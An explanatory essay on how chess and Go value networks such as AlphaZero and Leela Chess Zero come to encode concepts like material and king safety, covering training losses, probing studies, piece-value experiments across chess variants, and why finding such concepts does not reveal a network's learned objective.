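# Evaluation concepts inside chess and Go networks, and the objective those networks serve

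## What does a value network predict, and what would count as its objective?

The evaluation function of a game-playing program takes a position and returns a number for how good that position is for one side. For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote this function by hand, using evaluation concepts that human players already relied on, such as material (the pieces each side has left, weighted by strength), mobility (how freely those pieces can move) and king safety. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, was given none of these concepts. Its evaluation function is a neural network that learned from the results of games the program played against itself. Researchers have since found that they can read many of these concepts from the internal activations of the chess version. This raises the question of whether the program aims to have more pieces or keeps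 track of them because they help to predict who will win. The answer depends on what the network computes and what "objective" could mean for such a system.

### The network, its training and its search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the AlphaZero network as one function with two outputs:

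(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p is a list of probabilities over possible moves, and v is the value estimate, a single number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The input marks where each type of piece stands, now and over the previous seven half-moves, and adds a few facts that the rules require, such as castling rights and move counts. It does not include a material count or a king-safety score. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a chess network in which twenty blocks of layers process this input, and two small "heads" then compute p and v from the same final activations. "Value network" means the part that produces v.

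Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of a game, and the rules of chess supply the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Positions from the game then become training examples, each with that result as its label. Silver and colleagues generated 44 million chess games this way in about nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, lowers the following loss:

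l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the one that matters for evaluation. If the network gave a position v = 0.6, the penalty is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the player to move went on to win and (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 if that player lost. The middle term pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the moves the program's search preferred, and the last term keeps the weights θ small.

Squared error has a convenient property. Averaged over many games from the same position, the penalty splits into two parts:

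E[(z − v)²] = Var(z) + (E[z] − v)²

The network cannot affect the variance of the results, so the best it can do is set v equal to E[z], the average result. A position that leads to 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses should get 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A position that leads to 30% wins and 70% draws should also get 0.3, so the two have the same v. Nothing in this term favours high values. A network that outputs −1 for a position its side goes on to lose has predicted the result exactly and incurs no penalty.

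The average depends on who is playing. The labels come from games at the program's current strength, so v approximates the average result of that play, and is close to the result of perfect play only to the extent that the program's play is close to perfect. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero's chess concepts, describes the ideal when it says the program is trained to evaluate positions accurately on the assumption of optimal play. Some labels also come from unfinished games. In the training runs of McGrath and colleagues, the program played a fifth of its games to the end and in the rest resigned once its value estimate implied an expected score of 5% or less.

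AlphaZero chooses moves by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead through possible moves and replies. During training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the real position and follows a path through a tree of possible moves, favouring those with a high probability under p, few visits so far and a good average value. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it stops and uses the network's v for that position, because the search has no time to play out the rest of the game. The search then includes v in the running average for every move along the path. If the simulation reaches checkmate or a draw, the search uses the exact result instead of v. In match play, the program then makes the move with the most visits.

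Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional engine. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Evaluation by hand

The need for a stand-in is as old as computer chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began with the exact value of a position, which can only be +1, 0 or −1: won, drawn or lost with best play. One could find it in principle by following every line to the end of the game and working backwards. But with around 30 legal moves at each turn and some 40 moves in a game, there are about 10¹²⁰ lines to follow. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed to search a few moves deep and apply an approximate formula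 to the positions reached:

f = ΔP + 3(ΔN + ΔB) + 5ΔR + 9ΔQ + 200ΔK − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ stands for White's count minus Black's. The first six terms compare pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and kings. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns (three kinds of structural weakness), and M is mobility, measured as the number of legal moves. Shannon says these terms generalise from experience of many games and "only have a kind of statistical validity", and that almost any of them has a counterexample. He accounts for checkmate, the goal of the game, with what he calls an artificial device, valuing the king at 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else combined.

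Shannon's formula gives a nearly continuous range of scores, while the exact value of a position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon thought this was appropriate because, although the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one to a perfect player, a fallible player converts an extra queen far more reliably than an extra pawn. AlphaZero's v has intermediate values for much the same reason. If a position is a theoretical win but the program wins it only 70% of the time and draws the rest, the right prediction is 0.7.

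Almost seven decades later the leading engines still followed Shannon's plan. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that every strong chess or shogi program before AlphaZero relied on hand-written heuristics of this kind. Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's opponent in the 2017 match, multiplied each feature of the position by a weight and added up the results. Its developers had tuned the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic methods. McGrath and colleagues took the engine's published sub-scores as their main list of human concepts:

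| Concept | What Stockfish 8 scores |
| --- | --- |
| Material | A preset value for each piece, which changes with the phase of the game |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Pawns | Pawn structure, including isolated, doubled and backward pawns |
| Knights | Placement, with extra points for outposts that pawns protect |
| Bishops | Placement, with a penalty for standing on the same colour as pawns |
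| Rooks | Placement, with a bonus for open or half-open files |
| Queens | Placement, with a penalty for exposure to pins and discovered attacks |
| Mobility | The number of squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces bearing on the king's surroundings, and the pawn shelter |
| Threats | Attacks on pieces, including undefended ones |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with no enemy pawn in their way; the bonus grows as they near promotion |
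| Space | Safe squares for bishops and knights in the centre, on a side's own half |

A thirteenth entry, the total, combines the others. Each score is White's value minus Black's, and it blends a middlegame value with an endgame value according to how far the game has progressed.

This list no longer describes how strong engines work. Stockfish's developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, leaving evaluation entirely to neural networks. Training for the networks in Stockfish 18 can draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. People still use the list's terms to describe other systems. With Stockfish 8, anyone can print the material score separately and see how much it added to the total. According to the chess publisher ChessBase's account of the work by McGrath and colleagues,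 AlphaZero outputs a single number between −1 and +1 without stating the steps that led to it.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning to which AlphaZero belongs, has two separate words for what is good now and what promises good later. Reward is what the training process counts as good at the moment it happens. The value function gives the total reward still to be expected from a state onward, under a given way of playing. The Bellman equation, a staple of textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), ties them together:

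V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) [ r(s, s′) + V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. P(s′ | s) is the chance of reaching s′ from s, given how both sides play, and r(s, s′) is the reward for that step. A finished game has value 0 because no further reward can follow. The general form multiplies V(s′) by a discount factor for delay, which can be set to 1 when only the final result counts. AlphaZero fits v directly to final results rather than training on this equation, but the expected final result still satisfies it.

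In a made-up ending, White needs three good moves to win. White finds the rook capture in position A 50% of the time, the safe queen trade in position B 80% of the time, and the checkmate in position C 90% of the time. Any other move leads to a draw, and Black's replies are all forced.

| Position | Good move | Chance White plays it | Reward for the move | Value before the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
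| A | Captures a rook | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | Trades queens | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| C | Checkmates | 0.9 | +1 | 0.90 |

We calculate the last column from the bottom up. In C the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. B leads to C with probability 0.8 and earns nothing on the way, so its value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A's value is half of that, 0.36. Only checkmate earns a reward, but the value is above zero from the start and doubles when White captures the rook. Someone who saw only the value column might conclude that White was rewarded for capturing rooks.

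### Ends, means and two kinds of objective

Philosophers and AI researchers describe the difference between those columns as one between ends and means. A system pursues a terminal objective for its own sake. An instrumental feature matters only because it changes the chance of reaching a terminal objective. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an online reference entry, gives a test for telling them apart. One can judge an event's terminal value locally, whatever happens afterwards, but its instrumental value depends on the future it leads to and disappears if that future changes.

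To apply the criterion to the rook, suppose White could never find the mate in C, so every game ended in a draw. The capture in A would still put White a rook up, but the values of A, B and C would all fall to zero. The reward for checkmate would not change, though White would never receive it. Arbital adds that summing instrumental values gives no meaningful total, because it counts the same good repeatedly. The three values in the table, for example, add up to 1.98, even though White can win only once.

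Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains the distinction using data types, the categories that stop a programmer from adding a date to a name. Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but they are not interchangeable. In the essay's example, giving penicillin to a sick sister has an expected utility of 0.9 because it gives her a 90% chance of living, and living has utility 1. If the speaker came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, the expected utility of the injection would fall sharply, but the utility of her living would not change. Instrumental value therefore depends on beliefs about cause and effect. In AlphaZero, z has the type of a utility, and v has the type of an expected utility. Evidence that a concept helps to compute v shows, by itself, only that the concept is used in prediction.

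Yudkowsky also raises an objection to the simple definition: the speaker would not save the sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so even this end seems to depend on its consequences. The reply is that her life keeps its worth, but the loss of the Earth outweighs it. Chess largely avoids this complication because nothing in the game comes after the result. People disagree about how sharp the line between means and ends is in messier settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) applies the distinction directly to reinforcement learning, where a reward function expresses terminal goals and value expresses the reward that an agent can anticipate.

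Shannon included material in the formula as a means of winning, but the program that runs the formula doesn't represent this reason. It will give up a queen if its search finds checkmate or a larger gain of material a few moves later, but where the search stops, it compares positions by f alone. A lead of one rook scores 5 there, even in a position that no one could win. At that point in the computation, the machine maximises material, which Shannon treated as a means of winning.

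The training objective of a learned system is the quantity that its training process rewards, which can be read in the training code. For AlphaZero as a player, this is the result of the game, and for the value network alone, it is the accuracy of its predictions. The learned objective is what the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues anything, and it may differ from the training objective.

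Training on endings like the one above could produce either of two programs. One aims for checkmate and captures the rook because that helps, while the other aims for captures for their own sake and gives mate when nothing is left to take. As long as every capture in training also lies on the way to mate, both programs can play the same moves and collect the same rewards, so gradient descent does not favor either. They would play differently only in a position where taking the rook throws away the win.

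## What has been found inside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero?

A program that aims for checkmate and one that aims for captures can play identical moves throughout training, so a natural place to look for the difference is inside the network. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's chess network to find out which human concepts they could recover from its activations, at which layer, and how far into training. Several later studies of chess networks use their method.

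### Reading a concept off a layer

In their study, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. One function returns 1 if the side to move has bishops on both light and dark squares and 0 if it doesn't. Another returns Stockfish 8's king-safety score. They took 93 functions from Stockfish's sub-scores, split by side and by phase of the game. They wrote another 116 for narrower facts, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once.

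The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase's archive of human play, none of which AlphaZero had trained on. For a concept with a continuous score, the researchers used 100,000 distinct positions for fitting and 30,000 others for testing. They used the same positions for every version of the network, so any change in the results between versions had to come from the network.

The measuring tool is a linear probe, a simple regression that tries to read a concept off the activations:

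ĉ(s) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at the end of one layer, and w and b are the probe's weights. McGrath and colleagues chose them to minimise the squared error between ĉ and the true concept value, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. They kept the probe weak because a powerful one could compute king safety from the piece locations, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

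Researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at many checkpoints (saved copies of the network) over a million training steps. Probes for continuous concepts are scored by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

Two controls help to interpret the scores. The first is to fit the same regression to the raw input. No layer can contain information about a position that the input lacks, but a network can rearrange that information so that a weighted sum can recover the concept. If a probe succeeds on layer 10 but fails on the input, the network has done some of the work of computing the concept. The second is to replace the concept with random numbers, to check that the probe can't fit just any values.

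Probes could predict many of the concepts. They could predict almost nothing about Stockfish's total score early in training, but their accuracy began to improve after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onward, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts remained hard to predict throughout, especially those about pawns, such as the number on the same colour of square as their own bishop. This may be a side effect of the sparsity penalty, since there are more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe can't use information about all of them.

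McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's total. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about upcoming moves as well as the current position.

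### From concepts to the value estimate

A probe leaves open how a concept relates to the network's output. For this, McGrath and colleagues set the internal layers aside, computed the concepts directly from the board, and used them to predict the value estimate:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps any number to the range from −1 to +1 and is also the last operation in AlphaZero's value head. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2 and a rook a weight of 1 (made-up numbers), an extra pawn would give v̂ = 0.20, an extra rook 0.76 and two extra rooks 0.96. The second rook adds much less than the first because the game is already nearly won.

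In one version, the concepts were the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights settled near the textbook values that Shannon used. The other version used six of Stockfish's scores, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. Material began to contribute at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Space contributed late and only a little, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

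Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's co-authors, compared neighbouring checkpoints by eye. He received 100 games from each pairing and wrote his assessment before seeing the other quantitative results. The two accounts agree fairly well:

| Training steps | Measurements | Kramnik's view of the play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | Material begins to carry weight | Crude grasp of material; loses it in exchanges |
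| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to carry weight | Solid grasp of material; overrates its own attacks |
| 64,000 | Probes read Stockfish's total score well | Better on king safety; sacrifices material for long-term attacks |
| 128,000 | Piece weights are near the textbook values | Better at judging which attacks will work; takes sacrificed material, defends and wins |

All of this happens in the first eighth of training. The exact step counts come from one training configuration, and McGrath and colleagues expect the onset would shift if the program refreshed its self-play network more or less often.

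The regression shows that material balance partly predicts v from early in training. Because the regression doesn't use the network's activations, it can't show whether the network computes v by counting material. Material would also get a weight if the network relied on some other quantity correlated with it. Even a network that does count material would do so to predict a result.

### Do other networks show the same pattern?

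DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's network, so other researchers could not verify the results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on a family of Leela Chess Zero networks with the same design as AlphaZero's. They tested eight concepts and a set of random labels at 12 points in training. The results closely resembled those of McGrath and colleagues. The Leela network first came to strongly represent whether its side was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat.

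Hammersborg and Strümke had earlier trained small networks of their own through self-play on 4×5 and 6×6 boards, in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). On the smaller board, material advantage became readable from the network first, then threats to the opponent's queen, then the availability of checkmate. They suggest that material advantage appeared first because it is a simple proxy for who will win. Check remained only weakly readable even after the program had learned to play the small game to a draw, its correct result.

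Hammersborg and Strümke found that probes could read material advantage and mate threats from their 6×6 network at the very start of training. They attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which copy information forward from layer to layer. A concept that is readable before any learning can't be evidence of what the network has learned to give weight to, so comparing probe scores across checkpoints matters as much as the final score.

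The findings in Hex are partly different. In this game, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build an unbroken chain between their two sides of the board wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9×9 board. They probed for nine patterns that human players learn, such as the bridge, which is two pieces that the opponent cannot separate because there are two ways to join them. For a stricter control than random numbers, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They then counted only the accuracy above that of a probe on the scrambled boards.

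Probes could detect both immediate and longer-term versions of the patterns. Lovering and colleagues found that patterns of different difficulty developed side by side, with no obvious order from simple to complex. They also found that the program, when playing with search, began to handle the patterns correctly before the probes began to improve. The search seems to find a useful pattern first, and the network then learns it by training on the search's moves. The "material first" order may therefore reflect chess itself, or the concepts that chess researchers test, more than a general rule for such systems.

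### Why some material measures fade

In the AlphaZero study, the accuracy of the probes for three Stockfish scores (middlegame material, imbalance and threats) peaked at an early layer of well-trained networks and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. They think these concepts are probably intermediate computations, which help later layers but do not feed directly into the value estimate or the choice of move.

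Stockfish's measure of material, which includes terms for the particular position, fades in the later layers, but a simpler measure does not. McGrath and colleagues also tested the plain sum of each side's pieces, weighted 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. A probe can read either side's total at any layer, and even from the input. The difference between the two totals becomes readable only with training and gets easier to read with depth, so the last layers still contain a simple record of who is ahead in material. The researchers take the fading of Stockfish's measure partly as a sign that AlphaZero judges material differently from Stockfish, which players had already suspected from its games.

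The fading of Stockfish's material score in the later layers is consistent with material being a means, but does not show that it is one. If the last layers existed to report the score, one would expect it to be clearest there. But an "intermediate" computation is a step toward an output, which is different from something that matters only for the sake of something else. Imagine a network trained to predict how much material its side will have left when the game ends, and a program that chooses moves to maximize that number. Material would be the program's goal, but the current material score would still be used only to compute the forecast, and it could fade in the later layers for the same reason as in AlphaZero. Finding a measure that stays readable to the last layer would not settle the question either, since keeping such a measure could also help a network predict wins.

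The Hex study suggests another explanation for where concepts appear. Lovering and colleagues made two versions of each pattern. In one, the pattern was already connected to the player's edges, so using it won the game at once. In the other, it was not connected and could help only later. Probes detected the immediate version best in the final layers and the longer-term version best in the middle layers. The researchers saw a similar division in the chess results, with check clearest in higher layers and material imbalance in lower ones. They offer two possible reasons, which they did not test. Immediate concepts may feed straight into the choice of move, or they may need information from more of the board, which takes more layers to assemble. Either way, a concept's depth would depend on when it matters in the game and would not show whether the program values it for itself.

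In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations instead of its own games. Lomasov and colleagues probed it for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. The probes' accuracy reached 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the later layers as increasingly "alien".

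That is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. A concept that a probe can't find may have been used up or re-encoded, as McGrath and colleagues say of AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network that could in principle detect more complicated encodings. It did worse than the simpler probes, but it may have had too little data, since they had only 1,500 labelled positions from ordinary chess. They also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces. With their best method, probes fitted on ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these positions. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, though a probe fitted to one kind of position can also fail on another because of limits in the probe rather than the network.

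### Presence and use

A linear probe shows that a concept is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. A probe may even have detected a different quantity that correlates with the concept.

A network can represent a concept without using it to choose a move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill rating, including their mistakes. They selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one, then probed the network for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating, although at the lowest settings the network chose the best move only 14.4% of the time.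 The probes detected threats about equally well whether or not the network's move dealt with them.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose to 82.8%, so the activations already contained the information needed for the better moves.

Maia-2 is trained to imitate people accurately, while AlphaZero is trained to predict results. The 270-million-parameter transformer learned from another engine's evaluations. Researchers have read human chess concepts from all three networks. If networks with such different training objectives contain the same sort of concepts, we can't tell which objective a network had by finding those concepts in it.

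To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to examine its behaviour or change something inside it. Lovering and colleagues built Hex positions in which the program would win only if it used a pattern correctly. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns, but in about a quarter of the tests it wasted moves on "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one game, the program gave a higher probability to a move that prolonged play than to one that won at once, though it valued both above 0.98.

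For Leela, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced parts of the network with simpler components that they could follow step by step, and combined this with interventions on its activations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured more directly which concepts influence its moves. They applied the output stage that chooses moves to each of the network's 15 layers, to see what it would play if it stopped there. For each layer, they then calculated how much its preferred moves would change Stockfish's scores:

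Δc = Σ π(m) [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m, and c is a concept such as king safety. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves that created threats or exposed the enemy king. Later layers gave increasing weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift sometimes makes Leela discard the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move, usually as part of a sacrifice, and the final output replaced it. Leela's ability to look ahead still worked in these positions, so it did not cause the failure. When they pushed the activations at layer 13 away from the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6%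 to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions had a much smaller effect, so these results are good evidence that a preference for safety helps determine Leela's moves.

Safety is probably not an end in itself here, although it looks like one at first. In 97% of the failed puzzles, Leela's value head estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. Sandmann and colleagues explain the preference for safety as a habit that helps in most positions and carries over to rare ones where it does harm. When they ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training would have corrected the habit if such positions had come up. Given enough search, the full engine also finds the winning moves that the network alone rejects.

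## Why would a network trained only on wins encode material?

Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards material, yet McGrath and colleagues could read it from the network's activations. The loss function is enough to explain this:

1. The training signal for the value network is the result of the game.
2. The side with more material wins more often, so a network that takes material into account can predict results better than one that ignores it.
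3. Better predictions mean a lower loss, and gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. If the network is able to compute material, and its other features don't already supply the same information, training will tend to make it do so.
4. The same is true of any feature that helps to predict the result, whether or not anything rewards that feature.
5. We should therefore expect to find material in a network trained only on wins.
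6. We should also expect to find it in a network trained to finish the game with as many pieces as possible.
7. Finding material can't tell us which of these two networks we have.

The third step could fail for a particular network, for example if the network is too small. But the conclusion requires only that the fifth and sixth steps be about equally likely to hold. Suppose someone thinks an unknown network is equally likely to have been trained on wins or on final material, and expects to find material encoded with probability 0.99 in the first case and 1 in the second. Finding it raises the probability that the network was trained on final material from 50% to 50.3%.

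Detecting material in AlphaZero with a probe doesn't show that the network treats material only as a means to winning. The probe would give the same result for a network that had come to treat material as an end through some accident of training.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up win rates for a simplified game with no draws, in which each side is a piece up, level or a piece down.

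| Material | Wins | Losses | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A piece up | 80% | 20% | +0.6 |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A piece down | 20% | 80% | −0.6 |

Let m be the material difference (+1, 0 or −1), and let the value network be as simple as possible, with a single weight w:

v = w × m

Suppose a quarter of positions are a piece up, half are level and a quarter are a piece down. When the sides are level, v is 0 whatever the weight is, and the average squared error is 1. When one side is a piece up, the results have a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the network adds (0.6 − w)² to this by predicting the wrong average. The loss over all positions is therefore:

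L(w) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × [0.64 + (0.6 − w)²] = 0.82 + 0.5 (0.6 − w)²

A network that ignores material has w = 0 and a loss of 1. As w rises, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.82 at w = 0.6. Gradient descent therefore gives material a weight of 0.6, although the calculation includes no reward for material. The weight comes entirely from the win rates. It would be 0 if the players were so weak that an extra piece made no difference, and −0.6 if the side with the extra piece lost 80% of games.

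With the tanh function that ends AlphaZero's value head, the weight would be 0.69 instead, and a second extra piece would raise the value only from 0.6 to 0.88. Each extra piece multiplies the odds of winning versus losing by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 to 16:1.

A second network could be trained to predict the material difference at the end of the game. If a side that is a piece up finishes, on average, two pieces up, the best weight on material is 2. The two networks' material weights have the same sign, and their outputs differ only in scale. A linear probe would recover material equally well from both. It would do as well on a network that gave material a negative weight, because a regression that can recover a quantity can also recover its opposite. So a successful probe doesn't even show whether the network counts extra material as good or bad.

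The two networks do disagree about some sacrifices. Suppose White can give up the queen to force checkmate, or keep it and play on with a small advantage:

| White's choice | Expected result | Expected material at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sacrifice the queen and force mate | +1 | −9 |
| Keep the queen | +0.6 | +3 |

When a queen sacrifice wins the game but leaves the winner behind on material, a player that maximises the expected result gives up the queen, while a player that maximises final material keeps it. Both players' value networks may contain the same accurate record of who is ahead at each point. Only this kind of sacrifice distinguishes the players, because one that maximises material will also give up a rook to win a queen three moves later.

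### Programs that learned piece values from results

Researchers had trained programs of roughly this simple kind long before AlphaZero. Beal and Smith (1997) tried to learn the relative values of the chess pieces from self-play, and *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 1999) describes the experiments in full. The program's evaluation function only added up the pieces on each side. It had five adjustable weights, one for each type of piece except the king. All five started at 1, so a queen initially counted the same as a pawn.

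The program searched four half-moves ahead and chose at random among moves that led to the same material balance. An S-shaped function converted the balance into a probability of winning. After each game, a method called temporal difference learning adjusted the weights to reduce differences between successive predictions. The program learned without human games or a stronger opponent.

Smith ran the experiment five times, with 10,000 games in each run. In a typical run, the learned values put the pieces in the usual order after a few hundred games. The average values over the five runs were 2.7 pawns for a knight, 3.4 for a bishop, 5.0 for a rook and 11.5 for a queen. Each of the five sets of learned values scored 58% or 59% in a 2,000-game match against an otherwise identical program that used the textbook values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9.

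Smith then applied the method to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Shogi has no standard table of piece values, because experts prefer not to assign them. Five runs of 6,000 games all ranked the seven main piece types in the same order, from pawn to rook.

Inferring an objective from an evaluation concept is harder with these programs than with AlphaZero, because their evaluation functions contain only material. The chess program's developers trained it to predict who would win. But someone who inspected the finished program would find that it counts pieces and picks the move that leads to the best count, and might reasonably guess that it had been rewarded for captures.

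The learned values also depended on how the program played. When it chose its moves at random, it learned nothing useful in 10,000 games. With a very shallow search, it learned slowly and erratically, which Smith attributes to the program playing too poorly to turn an advantage into a win reliably. In the worked example, such play would produce win rates close to 50% whoever was ahead, and a weight close to 0.

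The value of a queen in pawns also varied with search depth, although the rules and the training signal were the same at every depth. A queen was worth between 7.3 and 8.1 pawns when the program searched one, three or five half-moves ahead, and between 10.7 and 11.5 when it searched two, four or six. Smith suspects that the evaluations are biased for or against the side to move, in a direction that alternates with depth, so part of this difference is probably an artefact.

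### Changing the rules

If a piece matters only because it helps to win, its value should depend on the rules that connect pieces to winning. Antichess is the clearest example. Players must capture whenever they can, and a player wins by having no legal move left, usually after losing every piece. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) estimated piece values from human games on the chess server Lichess. For standard chess, the estimates were 2.9 pawns for a knight, 3.2 for a bishop, 4.6 for a rook and 9.6 for a queen. For Antichess, the piece values were negative. Droste and Fürnkranz had earlier used self-play to learn piece values for Suicide chess, a related game, and two other variants. Those values were also quite different from the ones for standard chess.

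Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, made smaller changes to the rules. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on classical chess and on nine variants, with the same settings and a million training steps each time. For every set of rules, they then had the trained program play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. To estimate piece values, they used the same tanh formula of piece differences as McGrath and colleagues, but fitted it to the final results of the games instead of the value estimates. Dividing each weight by the weight for a pawn gives the value of the piece in pawns:

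| Variant | Change to the rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | Players can't castle | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | Players can't castle in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns can't move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Self-capture | Players can take their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
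| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins instead of drawing | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can also step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

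The largest changes are in the variants that make pawns more mobile. A queen moves the same way in Torpedo as in classical chess, but it is worth 7.12 pawns instead of 9.5. Torpedo pawns can reach the far side and promote much sooner, and in 28.7% of the Torpedo games a pawn promoted with one of the new double steps. AlphaZero's play fits the estimates. According to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later journal article on the same experiments, the program often favours giving up a knight or bishop for two pawns in Pawn-sideways chess, which would normally be a bad trade under classical rules.

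This is what we should expect if pieces are valuable as a means to winning. A win counted as +1 in every variant, but the value of the pieces changed with the rules that determine how they contribute to a win. A fixed reward of nine points for a queen would have been the same in every variant.

However, changing how the pieces move can show that a weight reflects what a piece leads to, but not whether it leads to wins or to more material. Suppose Tomašev and colleagues had rewarded the program for final material, with a fixed nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Pawns would have become more valuable to this program in Torpedo too, because a pawn that will soon become a queen raises the material a player can expect to have at the end.

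### Changing only the scoring

The Stalemate=win variant seems to avoid this problem. In both the variant and classical chess, the same moves are legal and the game ends at stalemate, when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. The only difference is that stalemate is a draw in classical chess and a win in the variant for the player who forces it. A program rewarded for final material would receive the same training signal under either rule, so its play should stay the same apart from random differences between training runs. A program rewarded for results would receive a different signal, which could change its play.

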